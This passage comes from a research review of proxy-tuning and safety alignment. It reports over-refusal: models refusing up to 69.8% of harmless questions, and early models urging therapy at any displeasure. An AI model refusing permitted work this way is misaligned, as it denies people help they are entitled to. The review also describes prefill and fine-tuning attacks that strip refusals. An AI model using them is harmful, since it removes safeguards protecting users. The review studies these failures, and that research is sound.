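Lyu and colleagues use this tendency to explain why safety training acts mainly on the first tokens. Training on a written refusal raises the probability of each of its tokens. The usual loss for a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the model's current probability for it, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit is *p* − 1. If the base model gives "cannot" a probability of 2% at the start of the refusal, the derivative is −0.98, so training pushes that logit up strongly. If the model already gives a later token 95%, the derivative is only −0.05, so the push is much weaker. The researchers prove a version of this result assuming that the base model is almost certain of the later tokens. The measured probabilities were nearer 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than the idealised one.

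Qi and colleagues point to the training data. People who write example responses do not begin explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse partway through. When a model learns from ratings of its own responses, it soon refuses from the first word, so it is never penalised for what it would have written after a compliant start.

To see where alignment had changed the models, Qi and colleagues had them read harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions and computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions at each position. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. This measurement has a direct bearing on guided generation, because the divergence at one position is

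$$
\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\left[\log p_{\text{aligned}}(v) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v)\right]
$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary and both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the two models are the small pair, the bracket is the tuning difference for token *v*. The KL divergence is then the average tuning difference, weighted by the guide's probabilities. A guide whose divergence peaks at the start supplies a large correction there and a small one later. For refusals, that is enough, since the large base model needs little help to continue. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a 7B guide removed all measured toxicity from a 70B model.

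### How many tokens alignment changes

Alignment leaves most tokens unchanged in ordinary responses too. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base version the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token.

On average, the base model ranked the aligned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call a position "shifted" if the token ranked lower than third. In three pairs of 7B models, based on Llama-2 and Mistral, 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. In one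 response about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and most of the words giving the breed's weight and length. The two models' predictions also grew more alike as the response went on.

These figures can understate the effect of alignment. The base model was always given text that the aligned model had written, so agreement at the fiftieth token does not mean that the base model would have written the first 49 on its own. The count also weights all positions equally, although one changed digit can make a calculation wrong and one changed word at the start can turn compliance into refusal.

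Fei and colleagues wanted to find the shifted positions without running the large aligned model. They compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on GSM8K and found that the base model tended to be uncertain where the two models' most likely tokens differed. When the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's was a different token over 90% of the time. That probability was below 0.5 at more than 80% of the shifted positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

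That result comes from mathematics problems, and uncertainty may be a poorer signal for safety. A base model can assign a high probability to complying, as in the worked example, where the probability was 98%. A rule that intervened only when the base model was uncertain would miss such a case. However, Fei and colleagues' guided models were safer than the base models, which suggests that base models are often uncertain about how to begin a response.

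They also tested whether a small aligned model could replace a large one at the shifted positions. The table gives the percentage of these positions where the large aligned model's top-ranked token was among the small one's top three. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Aligned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
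| Llama-2, 7B and 70B | 82.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 27B | 87.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0 | 42.7 | 46.9 |

The Llama-2 results on open-ended instructions give a favourable impression of how often the small and large models agree. The small OLMo model's top three choices included the large model's choice less than half the time, and that is a looser standard than requiring both models to make the same choice. This disagreement may harm refusals less than answers, because a refusal can begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize" with little difference in effect, while a different number in a calculation can make the answer wrong.

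### Easy to transfer, easy to undo

If harmlessness depends on the first few tokens, anything that changes those tokens should undo it. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the beginning of a harmful answer. The model produced harmful responses 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40. Varying the sampling settings, without a supplied opening, also produced harmful responses to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

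Further training gave stronger evidence, because the researchers could limit how much it changed the opening of a response. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. When the researchers ran this kind of attack with a heavy penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a light penalty on later changes, the rate reached only 4.6%.

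A guided pair should have the same weakness. In the worked example, the pair complies with the harmful request 4% of the time. Once it starts to comply, a guide like Llama-2-7B-Chat makes only a small correction, and the large base model tends to finish the answer. The pair could therefore do well on a standard safety test and still fail badly whenever its first few tokens begin a harmful answer.

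Further training can help a model refuse later in a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. This reduced the rate of harmful responses after five supplied tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%, while the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. A guide trained this way should also supply a correction at later positions. Qi and colleagues did not test it with a larger model, where the correction would have to outweigh the high probability the larger model already assigned to the next token.

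### Whether newer models are still shallow

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginnings of harmful responses. The models included Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. On one set of harmful requests, 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The test searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed responses that turned away from the harmful content in less formulaic words.

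The models could still recognise harm. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, many of the models stopped and refused. For Claude Sonnet 4, this brought the refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

How far into a response safety training affects a model's output depends on how the model was trained, as well as when. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on preferred and rejected responses with training that introduces the material in stages. Staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about safety differ greatly from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. A small model trained this way could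 keep correcting the larger model throughout responses to safety prompts and leave ordinary answers mostly unchanged.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models that write out their thinking before they answer, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, could predict whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the thinking.

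The decision whether to refuse still comes early, but a classifier that saw only the first word predicted it little better than guessing. This matters for guided generation because the tuning difference passes on the guide's token probabilities but not its internal state. A reasoning guide may be set to refuse before its words make the large model more likely to refuse. The end of the thinking can matter too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes partially aligned reasoning models whose internal refusal signal drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

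Some recent base models refuse harmful requests even without a guide. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, of 200 direct harmful requests, a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a Llama base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers may now filter pre-training data for safety or add safety examples to it. When a small model guides a base model like these and the pair refuses a request, the guide may have had little to do with the refusal.

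The subtraction removes whatever the two small models have in common, so it can even work against safety. Suppose a small base model already refuses 97.5% of the time and its aligned version refuses 99%. Alignment has multiplied the odds of refusing by only about 2.5. If the large base model refuses 2% of the time, applying that factor raises its refusal rate to about 5%, although the guide almost always refuses. Models from one family usually behave more alike than this.

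The Llama 2 results are still sound evidence for the narrower claim that a brief correction can carry a refusal over to the larger model if alignment taught the guide to refuse with a stock opening and neither base model would normally refuse. The results are much weaker evidence about guides with deeper safety training, guides that reason before answering, and base models that already refuse.

### Harmlessness that takes judgement

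Some developers no longer treat refusal as the main form of harmlessness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can. The paper begins with a failure of the older approach, which trained models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, fully answered a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request.

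The newer training scores each response for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product:

$$
r = h \cdot s
$$

In this training, an unsafe response receives no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal receives little if the model could have offered something safe. GPT-5 declined to give firework specifications but pointed to safety standards and certified equipment. In a controlled comparison, this training produced safer responses to ambiguous requests than refusal training did, and it did about as well on openly malicious ones.

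This behaviour would be harder for a small guide to pass on. The opening no longer determines whether the answer is safe, because a safe answer and a dangerous one can begin with the same general explanation and differ only in a later detail. The guide has to detect that the detail is dangerous and intervene there, but the large model may have learned more about the subject than the guide has.

Classifiers offer some evidence on how hard this is. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) finds that judging responses is harder than judging prompts for models of the same size, on all three benchmarks that label both. Size still makes only a modest difference. On responses, the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard averaged 81.3 and the 8B version 83.6. But a classifier judges existing text, while a guide has to steer an answer as the large model writes it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) separates these two skills and finds that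 some models do not recognise that a request calls for a limited answer, while others recognise it but fail to keep to the limits as they write.

Unintended harm is harder still. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) found that preference training on models that handle both images and text worked much better against openly malicious requests than against harmful consequences the user had not noticed. Long tasks raise a similar problem. A request to reorganise a company's files is innocent, and so is the first step, but the model may delete the only backup hundreds of tokens later. A guide that has learned only when to refuse has nothing to correct at the start.

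## Why answers lose quality under a small guide

A small guide can make a larger model refuse by changing a few words at the start of a response, but giving a good answer usually takes more than that. Guided models do nearly as well as directly aligned ones on some tasks and far worse on others, and the differences between these tasks give some clues to the causes.

### Proxy-tuning's results by task

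Liu and colleagues report that a 7B guide closes 88% of the gap for Llama-2-70B. That figure is the average of five results, which range from 53% to 121%. The table lists all five, using the scores in their paper. The last column uses Mitchell and colleagues' stricter scale, on which 0 is the small aligned model's score.

| Test | Gap closed, 13B (%) | Gap closed, 70B (%) | 70B, measured from the small aligned model (%) |
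|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 100 | 100 | – |
| Open-ended instructions | 95 | 97 | 70 |
| GSM8K | 77 | 53 | 31 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 82 | 65 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 105 | 121 | – |

With the 70B model, guidance matched direct alignment on ToxiGen and came close on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions. In mathematics it scored only 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for direct alignment.

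The written answers to TruthfulQA are the exception. The guided model gave an answer that was both true and informative 85.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the directly aligned 70B chat model. The guided model was more truthful (92.3% against 85.8%) and slightly less informative (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct training can damage a model's knowledge, whereas guidance does not change its weights. That may be right, but the 7B chat model alone also beat the 70B chat model, scoring 81.3%, so size does not help much on this test. When the same questions were multiple choice, the directly aligned model scored nine points higher than the guided model.

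Liu and colleagues also tried a guide trained for programming, CodeLlama-7B-Python. They tested it on CodexEval, a set of short Python functions to write, and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems from Stack Overflow. The scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts works.

| Model | CodexEval (%) | DS-1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guide alone (7B) | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Guide with 13B base model | 65.7 | 42.8 |
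| Guide with 70B base model | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B model trained directly on code | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The combination did worse than the guide in three of the four cases and less than two points better in the fourth, so anyone who already had the guide would have had little reason to run the larger model. Liu and colleagues explain this using the second reading of the formula, in which the two base models supply a correction for size. They suggest that this correction reflects what a general-purpose model gains from being larger, and that this gain helps little when a model has already specialised in code.

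When the guide was weaker at programming, the combined model easily beat the guide but was barely better than the large base model. Mitchell and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat as the guide, which solved 12.8% of the same Python problems on a single attempt. The 70B base model solved 20.7%, the combination 22.0%, and the 70B chat model 28.0%.

Guides trained for a single task did better than either. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on trivia questions, and the 70B model it guided answered 62.7% correctly, almost the same as a 70B model trained on those questions (63.1%). A 7B guide trained on GSM8K's own training problems scored 40.6% alone and 53.9% with the 70B base model. That is still well below the 67.9% of a 70B model trained the same way, but slightly above the 51.8% of Llama-2-70b-chat. The 70B base model therefore had enough mathematical ability to match its chat version, but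 the general-purpose 7B guide did not bring it out.

### Enlarging the base model or enlarging the tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested what each stage of training contributes. They combined a large base model with the tuning difference of a small pair, as in ordinary guidance. They also combined a small base model with the tuning difference of a large pair. This second combination has no practical use, because anyone who can run it already has the large aligned model, but it shows the effect of scaling up only the tuning.

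They used three model families:

- Llama-1, with base models of 7B and 65B and Vicuna models of 7B and 33B as the aligned versions
- Llama-2, at 7B and 70B
- Falcon, at 7B and 180B

In each family, the two combinations and the two aligned models answered 256 prompts from HH-RLHF and 256 from ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response. The helpfulness score was GPT-4's estimate of the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. The results below are scaled so that 0 is the small aligned model's score and 1 is the large aligned model's.

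| Combination | Factual accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model, small tuning | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Small base model, large tuning | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Enlarging only the base model gave about two thirds of the possible gain in accuracy but less than a third of the gain in helpfulness. Enlarging only the tuning roughly reversed these shares. The same ordering appeared in all six combinations of model family and prompt set.

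With the small base model, Falcon's accuracy scores were −2.39 and −1.53, meaning it made far more errors than the small aligned model. The researchers ran the 180B models at reduced numerical precision for this part, which may have lowered the quality of the text. The reported average of 0.31 is correct only if those two scores count as zero, and including them gives about −0.35. The averages for a large base model with small tuning agree with the individual scores.

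GPT-4's reliability as the judge is a weaker point. On a separate set of 100 responses, GPT-4 and paid human annotators agreed on only 61% about whether a response contained any factual error. The researchers closely examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. Random mistakes by GPT-4 would be unlikely to produce the same ordering six times, but it could result from a consistent preference for the style of heavily tuned models.

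Refusals do not seem to be the main cause of the lower helpfulness scores. The average helpfulness gain from a larger base model was about the same on HH-RLHF (0.31), which includes harmful requests, as on ELI5 (0.29), which consists of ordinary questions. Refusals could also have contributed, because a refusal would not satisfy the person making a harmful request.

The size of the helpfulness loss is less clear. For the Llama-2 models, Mitchell and colleagues' helpfulness figures were 0.31 and 0.40, while Liu and colleagues' results on open-ended instructions give 0.70 on the same kind of scale. The two teams used different prompts and scoring methods. In Liu and colleagues' test, the small and large chat models were also only eight points apart, so a small change in any score would change the 0.70 figure a lot.

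### Results on newer models

Fei and colleagues reran proxy-tuning as a baseline for their own method, using 200 questions from each of eleven benchmarks. The table compares proxy-tuning's averages on those questions with the individual models' averages on the full benchmarks.

| Model family | Large base | Small aligned | Proxy-tuning | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 56.7 |
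| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 61.2 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 39.2 |

In all three model families, proxy-tuning did better than either of the two models it combined but worse than direct alignment. The gap with direct alignment was largest for Gemma-2, at about 13 points.

Later studies have applied the rule to models that learned to reason through a problem at length. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used guides that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems, calculated from the paper's results.

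| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 45.3 |
| 7B guide alone | 50.9 |
| 32B base with 7B guide | 53.7 |
| 14B guide alone | 53.5 |
| 32B base with 14B guide | 56.2 |
| 32B trained directly | 58.8 |

By the paper's averages, the 7B guide closed 63% of the gap and the 14B guide closed 85%. Both pairs beat their guides on all six tests, but only by about three points on average. The 32B model with a 7B guide did no better than the 14B model alone, which would take much less compute to run. But when Ouyang and colleagues allowed several attempts at each problem, the 32B model with the 14B guide found a correct answer at least as often as the directly trained 32B model. They suggest that combining models makes the attempts more varied.

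In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller guide. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write long chains of reasoning, to guide Qwen2.5-32B on six tests of mathematics, science and programming. The guide alone averaged 33.1%, the large model alone 35.0% and the pair 42.5%. The pair scored higher than either model alone on every test, including the programming one. It closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model trained on 1,000 examples of long reasoning, but only 30% of the gap to one trained on 800,000.

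Hayase and colleagues used their byte-level method to guide Llama-3.1-8B with OLMo2-1B-Instruct. The pair solved 76.6% of GSM8K, compared with 55.3% for the base model and 51.9% for the guide. On AlpacaEval 2, a later version of AlpacaEval, the pair and the guide both scored 33.5%. Adding the larger base model made the guide's answers more accurate, but the judge did not choose them more often, much as in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment. Hayase and colleagues did not test a directly aligned Llama model, so we can't tell from their results how much quality is lost by guiding the model instead of aligning it directly.

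Guidance therefore still improves on both of the models it combines, but it usually falls short of a directly trained model where there is one to compare it with. These three studies don't show whether refusals still transfer better than competence, because none of them tested for harm. The best evidence for the full asymmetry still comes from Llama 2.

### Skills the guide never learned

A large model may learn more from alignment training than a small one can, such as how to plan a longer solution or better judge what a user wants. The difference between the tuned and untuned small models cannot supply a skill that the small model never learned.

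Experiments that vary the guide's size while keeping the same base model support this explanation. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, replacing a 7B guide with a 14B one raised the 32B model's average on all six tests. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 1.5B guide with a 7B one, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. The large model scored 14.6% without a guide and 45.8% when trained directly. They do not report the 7B guide's own score on this test, so the guided model may not have outperformed the guide alone.

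A larger guide is also more similar to the large model, so another possible explanation is that the small pair's correction is just as valuable but fits the large model badly. Ouyang and colleagues propose a similar explanation, based on their finding that the same 7B guide closed 84% of the gap for a 14B base model but only 63% for a 32B one. They also found that transfer was better when models of different sizes would make more similar corrections to the same text.

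The 7B guide raised the 14B model's average score by 8.7 points and the 32B model's by 8.4, so it helped the larger model almost as much. Direct training raised the averages by 10.2 and 13.5 points. The guide therefore closed a smaller share of the gap between the untrained and directly trained models at 32B, mainly because the larger model gained more from its own training. This suggests that poor fit between the guide and the larger model was not the main problem.

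Liu and colleagues' GSM8K results follow the same pattern:

| Base model | Points gained from the 7B guide | Points gained from direct alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 19.8 | 25.8 |
| 70B | 22.4 | 42.2 |

These experiments show that a small guide improves the large model less than training the large model directly would. The claim that particular skills are missing is an inference, since none of the studies identifies which ones. The guide's size is also not the only limit. The guide trained on GSM8K raised the 70B model's score to 53.9%, versus 32.0% with the chat guide of the same size, so a small model can pass on much more mathematical skill if its training focuses on mathematics.

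### Mistakes that come with the correction

As in the worked example, the correction can carry over mistakes the small model learned during alignment. It can also carry over a preference that suits a small model but leads a large one away from a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues' attempt to improve their guide gives the most direct evidence of this. They had both models answer each mathematics question five times, then paired correct answers from one model with incorrect answers from the other. The correct answer came from the guide in 43,209 pairs and from the large model in 11,974. They then trained the guide to prefer the correct answers in a sample of 10,000 pairs and tested the guided model on AMC23, another set of competition problems.

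| Guidance | AMC23, correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None (large model alone) | 57.2 |
| Original guide | 62.2 |
| Guide trained on both kinds of pair | 63.7 |
| Guide trained only where the guide was right | 57.2 |
| Guide trained only where the large model was right | 51.9 |

A guide trained only to fix the large model's errors lost the whole benefit of guidance, probably because it also overrode correct answers. The researchers did not count how often this happened. A guide trained only to leave correct answers alone did even worse, so the guide apparently needs to learn both when to intervene and when not to.

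In Fei and colleagues' tests with Gemma-2, averaging the probabilities of the large base model and the small aligned model scored 65.9, while proxy-tuning scored 61.2. Averaging includes all of the small model's gaps in knowledge, so proxy-tuning should have scored higher if its correction contained only the useful effects of alignment. Something in the correction seems to have done harm, but the scores do not show what. With Llama-2, however, proxy-tuning scored about five points higher than averaging.

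However, a guide can make many mistakes and still be useful. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve a 32B reasoning model that scored 45.8% on AIME 2024. Their 1.5B guide scored 30.0% on its own, but the pair scored 47.5%. The small model used in the subtraction was also a reasoning model, so most of the weaknesses of a 1.5B model would have cancelled out, leaving mainly what the guide had gained from reinforcement learning.

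There is therefore good evidence that a badly trained guide can cancel the benefits of guidance. None of these studies measured how much an ordinary chat guide's mistakes contribute to a result like the 32.0% on GSM8K, so this can only be inferred. Measuring it would require tracing wrong answers back to the tokens that the guide changed.

### Errors over the length of an answer

A solution to a mathematics problem, unlike a refusal, may need twenty correct steps. If each step were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution would be right 82% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 54%. A slightly less reliable model can therefore do much worse on long problems, although this calculation ignores that real models sometimes correct their errors.

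Guidance can help or harm a long answer at many points. Liu and colleagues found that it changed the base model's most likely token at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K, or about 27 times in a 200-token solution. The changes were most frequent at the beginning, but guiding only the first few tokens did not work well because the base model started repeating itself again. The share was higher on ToxiGen, at 24.6%, but the exact words matter less in a refusal.

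In mathematics, the guide's influence was strongest where a solution sets up a calculation. Liu and colleagues split each equation at the equals sign and measured how much guidance raised the probability of the tokens the 13B pair chose. The average increase was 0.131 on the left, which contains the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, which contains the result. A bad choice on the left can spoil the rest of the solution even if the later arithmetic is correct.

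One printed example shows how this can happen. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The 13B model, with a guide trained on GSM8K, correctly worked out that 13 eggs were left after breakfast. It then multiplied the four baking eggs by seven for no reason and subtracted 28 from 13. It gave the result as 15 and concluded that she earned $30, when the correct answer is $18.

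Zhang and colleagues describe similar failures in much longer answers. One problem was a game in which players take one or four tokens from a pile. The guided model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 as a losing position. This hid the regular pattern that would have solved the problem, so the model went back to checking one pile size at a time and ran out of space. In another case, it lacked a key geometrical idea and repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens of text before guessing. The researchers think guidance contributed by pushing the model to keep reasoning when it had nothing useful to add.

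These examples show that errors persist, but they do not prove that guidance causes more of them. Models without a guide also make such mistakes, and neither study compared guided and directly trained models on answers of increasing length. The idea that accumulated errors explain the loss in mathematics is therefore an inference.

Accumulated errors also can't explain everything. Guidance closed just 65% of the gap on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the answer is a single letter and errors have no time to accumulate. It closed 97% on open-ended instructions, which allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The number of decisions that all have to be right probably matters more than length, since one wrong step usually ruins a calculation, while a long explanation can contain a minor error and still win a comparison.

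### Refusal habits copied from the guide

A guide that refuses some harmless requests can also cause the large model to refuse questions it could have answered well.

Liu and colleagues' results show that the wording of refusals carries over to ordinary questions. They listed the words whose probability rose most under guidance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misleading but mostly harmless questions. One was "provide", which appeared most often in the phrase "I cannot provide". Stronger guidance made responses more truthful but, beyond a low strength, less informative. They suggest that the model was declining to answer more often.

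At normal strength the effect was small. The guided 70B model gave informative answers 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the base model and 93.8% for the directly aligned one. Refusals could explain at most a small part of the differences on this test, and they are unlikely to explain the low mathematics score, since math word problems rarely look dangerous.

XSTest is designed to measure over-refusal, unlike TruthfulQA, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues ran it on their combined models. How often a guided model refuses harmless requests will depend largely on how the guide learned to refuse.

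## The trade-off inside instruction-tuned models

A guide has its own balance between helping and refusing, which the tuning difference passes on to the pair. Studies of single models show fairly clearly why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and how far developers have reduced that conflict.

### The first measurements

Bai and colleagues collected people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then tested how well one model could learn both. They began with preference models, which score how much people would like a reply in a given conversation. The training mixtures ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, and each contained about 42,000 comparisons.

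Preference models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance (50%) on the other, so they had learned something systematically wrong for the other objective. This is probably because a model trained to prefer useful replies also prefers useful replies to harmful requests, the same replies that crowdworkers had picked as more harmful.

Training on both kinds of comparison mostly fixed the problem, and it worked better in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest of the seven models (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can judge each kind by its own standard.

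Another of their experiments also supports this. They built detectors from the models' internal activations, giving each detector ten harmful prompts as examples. The 52B model's detector scored a harmful prompt above an ordinary one about 94% of the time, and the smallest model's detector did so 86% of the time, a modest difference for a model about 4,000 times smaller.

The conflict doesn't arise with every pair of objectives. Large preference models trained to judge both summaries and helpfulness and harmlessness did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. A good summary rarely requires a harmful reply or a refusal, so the two sets of preferences rarely conflicted.

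The researchers then used the preference scores as rewards to train models that write replies. Some early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, and partly corrected this by including more helpfulness prompts. In the final comparison, crowdworkers could provoke a model trained only for helpfulness far more easily than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which they still rated as very helpful.

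### What small models lose

The same training also affected general ability, and this effect depended more on model size. Small models became worse at standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The 13B and 52B models improved when given no worked examples and stayed about level when given some. Python programming followed the same pattern, although the large models' gains were modest. A good prompt raised the 52B model's programming score slightly more than this training did.

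Guidance could pass these losses on to a large model, as in the worked example, even though aligning that model directly might have improved it.

How much this applies to current guides is uncertain. Nearly all the human comparisons were of text from 52B models, so the small models learned from judgements about replies quite unlike their own, and this mismatch may have caused some of the damage. Each model was also about four times the size of the one before it, so the series has no model between roughly 3B and 13B, while much of the work on proxy-tuning uses 7B guides.

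### How training fixes the balance

Bai and colleagues' preference models turn scores into probabilities. If reply *A* has the score *r*(*A*), the probability that people prefer it to reply *B* is

$$
P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}
$$

Suppose the request is for help stealing a neighbour's guitars, and the two replies are a refusal and a set of instructions. Every helpfulness label favours the instructions, every harmlessness label favours the refusal, and the harmlessness labels count λ times as much. If *d* is the refusal's score minus the score of the instructions, training minimises

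$$
L(d) = -\lambda \log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}
$$

The minimum is at *d* = log λ. With equal weights (λ = 1), the preference model gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. With λ = 2, it gives the refusal a 67% chance.

Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this. In the exact solution from the derivation of emulated fine-tuning, training multiplies the base model's odds of refusing by *e* to the power *d*/β, which here equals λ to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024 if λ is 2 and fall by the same factor if λ is one half. A small change in the mixture of labels could take a model from almost always complying to almost always refusing. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 and thought it had little effect during most of training.

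A model has to apply the same compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness to every request only if it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This would explain why the smaller preference models were more sensitive to the weights, though the experiments didn't test this directly.

Bai and colleagues suspected that a bare refusal is enough for a good harmlessness score, and one of their training runs fits this. The model's harmlessness scores reached the top end of the range in the human data while its helpfulness scores were still in the middle. Their data collection made this imbalance worse because each conversation continued from the reply that the crowdworker had marked as more harmful. The data therefore contained very few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, and a model could learn little from it beyond refusing.

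### Keeping the objectives apart

If the trouble comes from adding two kinds of preference into one score, one remedy is to keep two scores. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, trains a reward model *R* for helpfulness and a cost model *C* for harm. It then looks for the model π that solves

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le c
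$$

where *c* is the most harm the developer will accept on average. In practice, the method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Developers no longer have to guess the right weight in advance, but they still have to choose the limit, and a model can always meet the limit by refusing more.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, separate the objectives further by training a different model for each. They start with one instruction-tuned model and make four copies. One copy learns to prefer the more helpful reply in each pair and another learns from the same pairs with the labels swapped. The other two copies do the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the weights of the "unhelpful" copy from those of the "helpful" copy gives a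 helpfulness vector, φ<sub>help</sub>, and the same subtraction gives a harmlessness vector. The final model is

$$
\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}
$$

where each θ is a full set of weights and each η is a strength that can change without retraining. This resembles the tuning difference, except that it adds and subtracts weights instead of predictions, so all the models must have the same architecture and size. Developers can also set the balance during generation, by mixing the predictions of a helpful and a harmless model.

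The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored the replies (higher is better) and counted refusals on TruthfulQA, whose questions are harmless. Reward Soup averages the weights of a helpful model and a harmless one, and BFPO combines both kinds of preference into one ranking.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 |
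| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5 |

Models using preference vectors refused half as many harmless questions as models trained with Safe RLHF, and scored slightly higher on helpfulness and somewhat lower on harmlessness. The two methods with the highest harmlessness scores also had the highest refusal rates on harmless questions. But BFPO scored lowest on both harmlessness and helpfulness, so a less harmless method is not necessarily more helpful.

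In a small test with human raters, covering 100 questions, preference vectors had a win rate of 78% for helpfulness and 52% for harmlessness, compared with 32% and 55% for Safe RLHF. Liang and colleagues ran Safe RLHF, a competing method, themselves, and its results depended heavily on the starting model. With Mistral-7B, its helpfulness score dropped to 3.40, compared with 4.97 for preference vectors.

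A further experiment shows that helpfulness scores can be misleading. The four copies had learned directly from pairs of replies. When Liang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning instead, the Llama-3.1-8B model's scores from two automatic judges rose from 2.00 to 2.47 for helpfulness and from 3.25 to 5.93 for harmlessness. But the model also refused 69.8% of the harmless questions, up from 10.1%. The training method seems to matter at least as much as whether the objectives are separate.

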